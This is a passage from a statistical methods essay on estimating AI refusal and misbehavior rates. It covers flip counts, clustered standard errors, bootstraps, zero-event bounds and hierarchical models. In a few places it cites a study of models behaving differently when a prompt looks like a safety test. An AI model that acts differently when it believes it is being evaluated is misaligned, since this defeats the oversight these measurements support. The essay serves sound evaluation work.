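Fitting each group separately is simpler when the tester can identify the groups beforehand. In Larsen's figures, Llama 3.1 8B complied 5.9% of the time overall, while the copyright prompts had an average compliance rate of 46%. If the same model and judge produced both numbers, the copyright prompts account for nearly all the compliance. Two groups would then describe the data better than one curve, with copyright prompts spread around the middle of the range and almost all other prompts near zero.

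Fitting a mixture takes more responses per prompt than fitting a single beta curve. With two responses per prompt, no method can distinguish the three distributions in the table, because the results depend only on the average and variance of the rates. Even with 20 responses, a rate of 0 often can't be distinguished from a low one. If a model refuses a prompt 2% of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that 20 responses will include no refusals. A tester can check a fitted distribution by comparing its predicted counts with the observed ones, as in the beta-binomial example, or by fitting it to some of the responses and predicting the rest.

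### Why flip counts cannot be compared across studies

A flip count is the share of prompts whose repeated responses do not all get the same label. For a yes/no label, a prompt with rate p shows a flip in m responses with probability

1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ

This probability grows toward 1 as m increases unless p is exactly 0 or 1, so almost any prompt will flip given enough responses. In the widespread case, a tester who samples 5 responses per prompt would report flips on 21% of prompts, and one who samples 20 would report flips on 61%, even though both tested the same model on the same prompts.

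Larsen's range of 18% to 28% applies only to 20 responses per prompt, spread over four temperatures. The number of labels also affects the flip rate. Combining partial answers with full compliance lowered the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, while combining them with refusals lowered it to 11.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the judge lowered the rate from 32% to 27%.

The chance that two responses to the same prompt disagree is a better measure. For each prompt, a tester can calculate

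2k(m − k)/[m(m − 1)]

and average the results over prompts. The expected value is 2E[p(1 − p)] for any number of responses from two upward, so studies with 5 and 20 responses can report comparable figures. It is 9.6% in the beta-binomial example and 9% for all three distributions in the table. The studies still need similar prompts, labels, judges and temperatures.

Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt because, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of all 20 responses on only 92.5% of prompts. That advice suits a tester who wants to classify each prompt as refused or accepted. For estimating an average refusal rate, one response per prompt already gives an unbiased estimate, and a majority vote can introduce bias by counting a prompt that the model refuses 30% of the time as accepted.

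### Flips that come from the server or the judge

Some flips come from how a server runs the model. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs on 73% of Larsen's prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 18%. Larsen, like Thinking Machines, suspects that batching causes the variation. The labels changed on 5% of prompts for Llama and 9% for Qwen, so most differences in the text didn't affect the label.

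The judge also caused some of the flips. Across all temperatures, it gave different labels to the two responses in 3.6% of identical Qwen pairs and 0.4% of identical Llama pairs. A tester could estimate how much of the measured disagreement comes from labeling by running the judge twice on a sample of unchanged responses.

Batching also affects how a tester should schedule repeated runs. Twenty copies of a prompt sent in one burst may run under similar server conditions, so their responses may agree more than responses collected over several days. Sending the prompts in random order and spreading the repeats over time would capture more of the variation that users encounter. When comparing two versions of a model, the tester should alternate between them so that a busy hour on the server affects both.

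## Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

A clustered standard error doesn't require per-prompt rates to follow a beta distribution, as the beta-binomial model does. The tester only has to sort the responses into groups, called clusters, that are independent of one another. Outcomes within a cluster can be correlated in any way. Economists use the method routinely, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains how to apply it and when it fails.

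### Deriving the clustered standard error

Let y_gj be outcome j in cluster g. There are G clusters and n outcomes in total, with an average of ȳ. The variance of ȳ is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of outcomes, divided by n². If the clusters are independent, pairs from different clusters contribute nothing, which leaves

Var(ȳ) = (1/n²) Σ_g Σ_j Σ_k Cov(y_gj, y_gk)

The covariances are unknown, so the method replaces each one with the product of the two observed deviations from the average. Within a cluster, these products add up to the square of the cluster's total deviation:

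SE² = (1/n²) Σ_g [Σ_j (y_gj − ȳ)]²

Any one product is a very poor estimate of its covariance, but the errors tend to average out over many clusters. Miller writes this formula as the sum of the ordinary variance and the products for pairs of different outcomes in the same cluster. If those outcomes are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. Each cluster counts as a single observation if all its outcomes are identical.

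When every cluster has m outcomes, the total deviation of cluster g is m(ȳ_g − ȳ), where ȳ_g is the cluster's own average. Since n = Gm, the m's cancel. The usual correction for a limited number of clusters multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), which gives

SE² = Σ_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / [G(G − 1)]

This is the ordinary standard error of G averages. A tester with 20 responses to each of 50 prompts can therefore calculate the 50 refusal rates and analyze them as 50 data points. In the example with 100 refusals in 1,000 responses, suppose eight prompts had 11 refusals each, one had 12 and the rest had none. The clustered standard error is 3.05 points, almost the same as the 3.07 from the design effect. Calculating it doesn't require estimating an intraclass correlation.

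Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM asks the same math questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
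| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio depends on the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H if the clusters in each benchmark are about equal in size. RACE-H has a low ratio partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. MGSM most resembles a refusal test with several wordings per request, since translating a question changes its wording but not its meaning.

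*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a Python library for error bars, attributes the threefold increase to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller's clusters consisted of different questions about a shared passage. Repeated responses can still have an effect of similar size, as in the 50-prompt example, where the ratio is 3.2.

### Resampling whole requests

The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. For a test with N requests, it works like this:

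1. Draw N requests at random from the tested ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Each time a request is drawn, include all its wordings and all their responses.
3. Calculate the behavior rate in this new dataset.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, often 10,000.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the 95% interval.

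*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when language models should disregard stored memories, uses this procedure for its failure rates. It treats the prompt entries as independent draws from a wider domain and keeps all the responses to an entry together.

If the 50 prompts in the refusal example are separate requests, the bootstrap interval is about 4.4% to 16.5%. This is slightly higher than the earlier interval of 4.0% to 16.0% because a resample can include many extra copies of the nine refused prompts but can't include fewer than zero.

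Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula gives much the same answer. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the ratio of two refusal rates. It also makes paired comparisons easy, because each draw of clusters can be applied to every model and condition, as in *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models. *MisleadQA* also treats a rate as undefined, not zero, when its denominator is zero. This matters for rates such as the share of refusals that cite a policy, because a resample may contain no refusals.

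Some testers also resample the responses within each prompt they draw. This counts the random variation in responses twice, because each prompt's observed rate already includes it. The effect is small with 20 responses per prompt, raising the standard error in the example from 3.05 to about 3.1 points, but it could be considerable with only two or three.

### Choosing the level

A tester with several wordings per request could cluster by prompt or by request. Suppose the 50 prompts are 10 requests, each with its own five wordings. Suppose also that two thirds of the prompt-level variance is between requests and one third is between wordings of the same request.

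| Cluster by | Number of clusters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Response (no clustering) | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| Prompt | 50 | About 3.0 points |
| Request | 10 | About 5.8 points |

For a claim about new requests, standard errors are correct only if they are clustered by request, because outcomes for different wordings of the same request are correlated. Clustering by request also accounts for correlation among responses to the same prompt, because the formula allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster.

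The tester should therefore cluster by the largest unit that was drawn independently, which may be larger than a request. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of refusals by models that read images, resamples images and keeps all the questions about each one. When the right unit is uncertain, a tester can try several. *MisleadQA*, for example, repeats its analysis with 132 broader groups of items that may depend on one another.

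MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb: cluster at the broadest feasible level, or at whichever level gives the largest standard error. They consider the largest-error rule safer when there are few broad clusters, since standard errors based on few clusters tend to be too small. However, it may make intervals wider than necessary. Researchers can also choose the level with a statistical test, but intervals will be too narrow whenever the test fails to detect real correlation between the smaller clusters.

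The right level of clustering also depends on the question. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal on their protein-research prompts were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for others. Clustering by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3, while clustering by model gave 5.7 to 77.6. They treat the wider interval as the right one because provider varies across models, not prompts, and the analysis had only 18 models.

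Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because clustering by model treats the four Anthropic models, out of 18, as independent, although a shared content filter probably produced many of their refusals. MacKinnon and colleagues warn against clustering at a finer level than the one at which the factor of interest varies. Here that level is the provider, and clustering by provider would put all four Anthropic models in one cluster. The data can be used to describe how these Claude models behaved, but not to estimate how much a new Claude model might differ.

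### Shared templates and two-way clustering

Clustering by request works for a nested design, but in a crossed design it misses the error from choosing the shared templates. Let w̄ be the average effect of the chosen templates, and leave out interactions and chance. The average for request i and the overall average are then

ȳ_i = μ + a_i + w̄

ȳ = μ + ā + w̄

Subtracting one from the other removes w̄. If the templates happen to raise every request's refusal rate by 4 points, the estimate is 4 points too high, but the differences between requests stay the same and so does the standard error. The bootstrap doesn't capture this error either, because every resampled request uses the same templates.

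*Two-way clustering* allows correlation between any two responses that share a request or a template. It calculates three variances with the clustered formula and combines them:

V = V_request + V_template − V_prompt

Two responses to the same prompt share both the request and the template, so V_request and V_template both include that pair. Subtracting V_prompt corrects the double counting.

Suppose a tester applies five templates to 200 requests and collects one response per prompt. The refusal rates for the templates are 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%.

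| Clustering | Variance (squared points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| By request | 2.7 | 1.6 points |
| By template | 2.0 | 1.4 points |
| By prompt | 0.9 | 0.95 points |
| Two-way | 2.7 + 2.0 − 0.9 = 3.8 | 1.9 points |

The 95% interval widens proportionally more than the standard error, because five templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates vary. A cautious tester therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t distribution for five clusters. The interval is then 4.6% to 15.4%, instead of 6.8% to 13.2% with clustering by request alone.

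Because the formula subtracts a term, it can produce a variance that is too small or even negative. MacKinnon and colleagues note that leaving out the subtraction avoids this and is valid in large samples under some assumptions. In the example, leaving it out would raise the standard error to 2.2 points. No formula can correct for testing only a single template. V_template is then exactly zero and V_request equals V_prompt, so the formula with the subtraction gives a standard error of zero.

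Some studies account for only one of the two groupings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples 53 groups of results, called runners, and then the cases within each. Different runners share cases. According to the paper, correlation within runners is dominant, and the method corrects for it but is not a full two-way resample. This is reasonable if shared cases matter little, but the same shortcut would be risky for a refusal test with five shared templates.

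### Few clusters and unequal clusters

Clustered standard errors rely on having many clusters. Suppose 2 in 11 prompts are refused 55% of the time and the rest are never refused. A tester who draws 10 prompts has about a 13% chance of drawing none that are ever refused. The estimate is then 0% with a standard error of zero, so a nominal 95% interval has at most 87% coverage, however many responses the tester collects per prompt.

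Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed.) They drew 100 true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It did so less often in smaller datasets, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

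In another simulation, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions into tasks whose success rates varied. Ordinary and clustered intervals both had too little coverage in small datasets. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every dataset size. The conditions were demanding, because the intraclass correlation averaged about 0.6 and the datasets had at most 100 questions, grouped into even fewer independent clusters. The results are a good reason to distrust clustered intervals from 10 or 20 requests, but they are weak evidence about intervals from 500.

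One remedy is to replace 1.96 with the critical value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.01 for 50 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5. This allows for uncertainty in the standard error, but it assumes that the cluster averages are roughly normal, and refusal rates tend to be near 0 or 1. It also has no effect when the standard error is zero. When Bowyer and colleagues used t intervals to compare two models, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

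The *wild cluster bootstrap*, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using routinely, tests one possible rate at a time. To test whether the true rate could be 5%, for example, the tester would:

1. Subtract 5% from every outcome.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster and, on tails, reverse the sign of all its deviations.
3. Add the 5% back and calculate how many clustered standard errors the new average is from 5%.
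4. Repeat this many times, and reject 5% if the real data lie further away than at least 95% of the simulated datasets.

The interval contains every rate that the test does not reject. With five clusters there are only 32 patterns of coin tosses, and the real pattern and its mirror image are always equally extreme. The smallest possible p-value (the share of patterns at least as extreme as the real data) is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, so the test cannot reject any rate at the 5% level. The coin tosses also create symmetrical errors, which makes the method less suitable for rare behaviors, where the errors are strongly skewed.

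A separate problem is that one very large cluster can make the clustered standard error too small. Suppose a tester has 20 responses to each of 19 requests and 620 responses to one more. The model never refuses the request with 620 responses, refuses each of four others 19 times out of 20, and never refuses the rest. The pooled refusal rate is 7.6%, with a clustered standard error of 6.0 points. This standard error is too small because the large request pulls the pooled rate toward its own rate of zero, and so appears to deviate little from the pooled rate.

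The *jackknife* can reveal such a problem by leaving out one cluster at a time. If π̂₍g₎ is the rate without cluster g, the variance estimate is

V = [(G − 1)/G] × Σ_g (π̂₍g₎ − π̂)²

In this example, removing the large request raises the rate from 7.6% to 20%, and the jackknife standard error is 12.6 points, twice the clustered standard error. With equal clusters and a simple average, the two methods give the same result. MacKinnon and colleagues report that simulations suggest jackknife-based tests are usually the most reliable of the standard versions, though sometimes too cautious.

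The tester should also consider whether to give the large request 62% of the weight. If it has more responses only because of how the test was run, averaging the refusal rates of the 20 requests makes more sense. That gives a refusal rate of 19% with a standard error of 8.7 points.

### Rates near 0 or 1

Even with many prompts, clustered and bootstrap intervals can be unreliable if too few prompts show the behavior. Suppose one of 50 prompts produces a refusal every time and the others never do. The estimated rate is 2%, and the clustered interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. The bootstrap avoids negative values, but its upper limit is also about 6%. If every prompt has a rate of 0 or 1, the tester can apply the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact method for independent yes/no outcomes, to the 50 prompts, which gives an upper limit of 10.6%.

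Rare events can also make the bootstrap unstable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using only 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the usual clustered test gave a p-value of 0.025, while the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the difference to a few resamples with almost no harmful responses, whose standard errors were unreliable, and treats 0.025 as its main result. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of resamples, which gives that choice some support. But the usual test also depends on having many clusters, so the two p-values together are better read as inconclusive.

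The bootstrap fails when every outcome is the same, because its interval then has zero width. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali. Where a model refused all 100, the paper instead reports a *Wilson interval* of 96% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a method for yes/no outcomes, keeps a sensible width at 0% and 100%. It works here because each prompt has a single label.

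The same formula can make the interval too narrow when responses are repeated. Weidener and colleagues sent 15 clearly dangerous prompts to each model five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, and the published Wilson interval for each, 95.1% to 100%, treats the 75 responses as independent. Counting only the 15 prompts gives an interval of 80% to 100%. The researchers expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of such prompts, but 15 prompts are too few to show that a model does so without assuming that repeated responses are independent.

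Chandrahas warns that Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals require independent scores and recommends the library's cluster bootstrap for correlated ones. This works for intermediate rates, but when the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the cluster bootstrap interval also has zero width.

### No events in 1,000 responses

Safety tests often find no misbehavior. Suppose a test draws 50 prompts independently, samples 20 responses to each, and finds none. If all 1,000 responses were independent, a behavior rate of π would give this result with probability (1 − π)^1000. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper bound on π of about 0.3%. Any higher rate would produce at least one instance of misbehavior more than 95% of the time.

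A bound that assumes only that the prompts are independent is much higher. If a prompt has a rate of p, the chance that all 20 responses are clean is (1 − p)^20, which is never more than 1 − p. Averaged over the target population, the chance that a randomly drawn prompt produces no events is therefore at most 1 − π. The chance that all 50 prompts produce none is at most (1 − π)^50, and setting this to 5% gives

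π = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The worst case is a population in which 5.8% of prompts always cause the misbehavior and the rest never do. A tester would draw 50 harmless prompts from that population 5% of the time, and repeating those prompts would reveal nothing. (These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 50 prompts is 7.1%.)

Assuming a beta-binomial model with a known intraclass correlation gives bounds in between.

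| Assumption | Upper bound on the behavior rate |
|---|---|
| All responses are independent | 0.3% |
| Beta-binomial, intraclass correlation 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Beta-binomial, intraclass correlation 0.5 | 1.7% |
| Beta-binomial, intraclass correlation 0.9 | 4.3% |
| Only the prompts are independent | 5.8% |

The data can't show which of these bounds is right, because 1,000 identical outcomes contain no information about how events would cluster. A tester could use the correlation from a similar test that did find some misbehavior, but that correlation could be far too low if this test has even one trigger that the similar test lacked. Without such evidence, 5.8% is the safer figure to report.

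The bound is higher still if the prompts are not independent. If the 50 prompts were five wordings of each of 10 requests, the effective sample size would be 10, and the bound would be 26%.

The same reasoning applies to tests with a few events. A prompt's rate can't exceed its chance of producing at least one event in 20 responses, so an upper bound on the share of prompts with any event is also an upper bound on the behavior rate. If two of the 50 prompts each produce one bad response, the estimated rate is 0.2%, while the bound is about 12%. This bound is very conservative because it counts a prompt with one bad response in 20 as if all 20 were bad. A tighter bound from the same data requires an assumption about how per-prompt rates are distributed.

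## Hierarchical models compared with clustered errors

A clustered standard error measures the uncertainty of an average rate across prompts. A *hierarchical model* also estimates how the rate varies between prompts, by treating each prompt's rate as a draw from a distribution and estimating that distribution from the data. This can narrow the interval and help answer more questions if the assumed distribution resembles the real one. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both argued for hierarchical models in AI evaluation, while several researchers who measured refusals chose clustered errors instead.

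### Why model each prompt's rate

An average refusal rate can hide the harmful prompts a model is least likely to refuse. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate refusal probability for each of 100 harmful prompts sent repeatedly to GPT-4o-mini. Unlike a clustered standard error for the average refusal rate, such estimates can show the lowest refusal probability among the prompts, or how many prompts the model refuses at least 95% of the time, with an interval for either number.

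Kher and colleagues gave each prompt its own independent *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the tester assumes before seeing the data. The responses to one prompt then don't affect the estimate for another. This is simple, but it can distort an average. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Don't Pass@k* that with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the estimates rank language models exactly as plain averages do. But the estimated rates can be far off. Suppose a tester collects five responses to each of 100 prompts and finds no misbehavior in any of the 500. With a uniform prior, the estimate for each prompt is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, so the estimated behavior rate is also 14%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 17%.

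A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the distribution of rates from all the prompts together. If almost no prompts produced misbehavior, the fitted distribution puts most rates close to zero.

### A logistic model for refusals

Let Y_ivr equal 1 if response r to request i in template v is a refusal, and 0 otherwise. A logistic hierarchical model for a crossed design is

Y_ivr ~ Bernoulli(p_iv)

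log[p_iv/(1 − p_iv)] = β₀ + a_i + w_v + (aw)_iv

a_i ~ Normal(0, σ²_a), w_v ~ Normal(0, σ²_w), (aw)_iv ~ Normal(0, σ²_aw)

The random effects for request, template and request-by-template play the same roles as in the earlier mixed model, but they now shift the log-odds of a refusal, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 2% rate to about 5% and a 50% rate to 73%. The model has no residual term because the Bernoulli distribution accounts for the chance variation between responses. In a nested design, requests share no templates, so w_v drops out and (aw)_iv becomes the effect of a wording within its request.

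Software can fit this model by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods. A Bayesian fit requires priors for β₀ and the three standard deviations. It produces thousands of *posterior draws*, each a set of parameter values that is plausible given the data and the priors.

### How partial pooling works

Suppose the fit gives β₀ = −4, with variances of 3 for requests, 0.25 for templates and 0.75 for the interaction. The log-odds then have a total variance of 4 across prompts, or a standard deviation of 2, and the average refusal rate is 6.8%. If one prompt has 3 refusals in 3 responses, its observed rate is 100%, but three responses are weak evidence that its true rate is so far above the average.

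Partial pooling combines the two pieces of information. For each possible rate p, it multiplies how common that rate is in the fitted distribution by p³, the chance of three refusals in a row. Averaging p with these weights gives

estimated rate = E[p × p³]/E[p³] = 0.0063/0.0102 ≈ 62%

| Refusals | Observed rate | Separate estimate with a uniform prior | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% | 3.6% |
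| 3 of 3 | 100% | 80% | 62% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The pull toward the group mean weakens as responses accumulate. (The table treats the fitted values as exact and ignores other prompts. If the model also refuses the same request in other templates, the full calculation gives a higher estimate than 62%.)

This helps a tester find the prompts that cause the most trouble. Among hundreds of prompts with three responses each, some will get three refusals mostly by chance, and ranking the prompts by observed rate would put those at the top.

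### The average prompt and the typical prompt

To turn the fitted model into a behavior rate, the tester has to average the logistic curve over the random effects:

π = E[logistic(β₀ + u)], where u ~ Normal(0, σ²_a + σ²_w + σ²_aw)

The mean refusal rate across prompts is 6.8% in this example. Setting the random effects to zero and reporting logistic(β₀) understates it at 1.8%, which is the rate for the median prompt. When refusals are rare, prompts with unusually high log-odds raise the mean more than prompts with unusually low log-odds lower it, because a rate can rise far above 1.8% but cannot fall below zero.

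| Standard deviation of log-odds across prompts | Rate for a typical prompt | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 12.6% |

The typical prompt's rate can be far from the mean rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses to 50 prompts, the refusal rate was 10% and the intraclass correlation was 0.5. A logistic model with β₀ = −5 and a standard deviation of 3.4 roughly matches both. The typical prompt then has a refusal rate of 0.7%, so reporting it as the behavior rate would understate the mean by a factor of about 14.

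In a Bayesian fit, the tester repeats the averaging for every posterior draw, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. What the tester averages over depends on the claim. For a claim about new requests and templates, the tester simulates new random effects for both. If the product will always use one template, the tester keeps that template's effect w_v fixed. For a claim about the 50 prompts alone, the tester averages those prompts' estimated rates.

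### What the two institutes found

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI's framework and software for fitting Bayesian hierarchical models to evaluation results. One example combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding questions (about 47%) and 6,768 reasoning questions (about 84%). A plain average over all answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores.

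Most of this difference comes from the choice of weights. A tester could get about 66% without a hierarchical model by averaging the two domain scores directly. Luettgau and colleagues reply that such an average would lack a reliable standard error. That is a fair point, but two domains give any method very little information about how much domains differ in general.

Their third example makes a stronger case. It uses 11,650 attempts by four language models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with some models run at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues compared a binomial model, which gives each task one difficulty shared by all the language models, with a beta-binomial model, which also lets the success rate vary across combinations of task, language model and effort. The beta-binomial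 model did better on WAIC, a measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items and the cluster bootstrap. The cluster bootstrap's estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

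Stable estimates are useful when each attempt is expensive, but they are not necessarily accurate. A strong prior also makes estimates stable, because the data can hardly move them, and an estimate fixed at zero would be perfectly stable. To show that the hierarchical interval is better, a study would have to report how often each interval contained the right value, using either simulations with a known true effect or small samples checked against a much larger one. A Bayesian beta-binomial model passed this kind of test in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

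Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler averages, using simulated data and the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual set of exam questions. For generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions beyond the benchmark, the two methods gave much the same estimates, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals when they were well specified. NIST notes that testers can check some of the extra assumptions that mixed models require.

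The mixed models also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels hardly predicted how hard a question was for the language models. In a refusal test, such estimates could help find requests with typos or scoring faults, because their refusal rates may be far from those of similar requests.

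### Priors when templates are few

With hundreds of requests, the data usually outweigh any reasonable prior on how requests vary. A test may have only three or four templates, so the prior on how templates vary has more influence. With a single template, the prior alone determines how much template variation the interval includes.

The prior's scale can considerably affect the uncertainty in a behavior rate. Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors (the positive half of a normal distribution) with scales between 0.1 and 1 for their standard deviations. Shifting the log-odds of every prompt by a small amount changes the average rate by roughly that amount times the sample-level variance, which was 0.045 in the 50-prompt example. If the tester used one template and gave σ_w a prior scale of 0.1, template variation would contribute about 0.5 points of uncertainty, and the total standard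 error would be 3.1 points. With a scale of 1, it would contribute about 4.5 points, and the total would be about 5.4.

Even priors described as mild can conflict with the data. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of 0.1, so a standard deviation above 0.2 has only about a 5% chance. Yet the two domain scores differ by about 1.8 in log-odds. With thousands of answers, this prior barely affects the scores, but it would pull down the estimated spread between domains and understate the uncertainty in predictions for a new domain.

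*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) shows how a strong prior can change a conclusion. In its simulated example, model B is slightly better than model A on one of three tasks and equally good on the others. The bootstrap interval for A minus B runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points, entirely below zero, which correctly indicates that B is better.

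However, their priors were centered on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, with the weight of about 4,000 answers per task. Those priors alone imply a difference (A minus B) of roughly −3.9 to −1.1 points, so they favored B clearly before any data were collected. This is legitimate if the tester has that much earlier evidence. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge can be hard to turn into a distribution. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that they are stated openly, so critics can challenge them. Critics can do this more easily if the tester also publishes the results under a tighter and a looser prior.

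### The wrong shape and missing terms

A hierarchical estimate depends on assumptions about how prompts differ, while the average of the observed outcomes does not. These assumptions matter especially for rare behaviors, where a few prompts in the tail of the distribution account for much of the mean rate. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, one of 20 items produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses from one model. Twenty items are too few to tell whether that item belongs to the tail of a normal distribution or to a separate group.

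A model can also omit real variation. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* starts from a model in which the log-odds of success depend on an AI agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Repeated runs on a mathematics contest and on Toolathlon, another benchmark for agents, varied more than this model predicts. Adding a beta-binomial term improved the fit markedly. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but it showed that the standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty. Omitting the request-by-template term from a model of refusals would probably understate the uncertainty in a similar way.

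The study of evaluation context measured how describing a prompt as part of a safety evaluation affected refusals, and how post-training changed that effect. Its planned analysis used clustered errors because 20 items were too few to estimate the variance components precisely. It also fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model as a check.

| Method | Estimated change in log-odds | Standard error or posterior standard deviation | 95% interval |
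|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered errors | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.39 to 0.94 |

The two methods agree on the direction but differ greatly in how strong the evidence appears. The study attributes the narrower interval partly to the hierarchical model's assumptions and partly to an approximate fitting method that understates uncertainty in small samples. The interval is probably also narrower because the hierarchical model let items differ in their baseline refusal rates but not in how strongly they responded to the framing. Clustered errors allow for both. To match them, the hierarchical model would need a random effect for each item's response to the framing, which would be even harder to estimate from 20 items.

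The two methods also estimate different quantities. The hierarchical coefficient is the change in log-odds for a given item, while the coefficient from the model with clustered errors is the change in the overall log-odds across items, which is usually smaller when items differ. To compare them fairly, a tester should convert both results into refusal rates.

### When the software cannot settle on an answer

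Rare behaviors make hierarchical models hard to fit. If a template never produces a refusal, the likelihood keeps rising as its log-odds fall, and only the assumed distribution keeps the estimate finite. With few events, a low β₀ and a large spread between prompts may fit the data about as well as a higher β₀ and a small spread. The software may stop early, move back and forth between such solutions, or estimate a variance as zero.

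Luettgau and colleagues recommend several checks for Bayesian fits. The software runs several independent chains of draws, and R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1. There should also be few or no *divergences*, which are warnings that the software could not follow the shape of the distribution. Writing a request effect as a_i = σ_a × z_i, with z_i drawn from a standard normal distribution, often reduces them. These checks cover only the computation, so a badly chosen model can pass all of them.

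Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalyzed a test of whether 20 language models did worse when the names and numbers in 100 mathematics questions changed. Their logistic model had a random effect for each original question and its 50 variants, but several fits to this large dataset did not converge. They switched to resampling whole questions and refitting the model 2,000 times after reviewers asked for more checks. The number of language models with a significant change fell from ten to eight, and some of the disagreements between the two methods involved fits that had produced no warning.

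Their solution combines the two approaches, with a hierarchical model for the estimate and a cluster bootstrap for its uncertainty. However, they discarded any refit that produced a warning, and the discarded datasets may be the most extreme ones, which would make the interval too narrow. The same concern applies to the evaluation-context study, which had to drop 26 of 1,000 bootstrap datasets when estimating harmful compliance, even though its model had no random effects.

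### Checking the fit against simulated data

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether the fitted model could have produced data like the real data. For a refusal test, it has four steps:

1. Take one posterior draw of the parameters.
2. Simulate a complete test with the same numbers of requests, templates and responses.
3. Calculate features that matter for the claim, such as the number of prompts with no refusals or the spread of the template averages.
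4. Repeat this for many draws, and see whether the real values fall well outside the simulated range.

The 50-prompt example, in which nine prompts had 11 or 12 refusals each and the rest had none, shows why this is worthwhile. The logistic model with the same average and intraclass correlation predicts that about 11 of the 50 prompts will have between one and five refusals, but the real data have no such prompts. A dataset simulated from that model would also have none only a few times in a million. The tester should therefore try a mixture model with a separate group for prompts that the AI never refuses.

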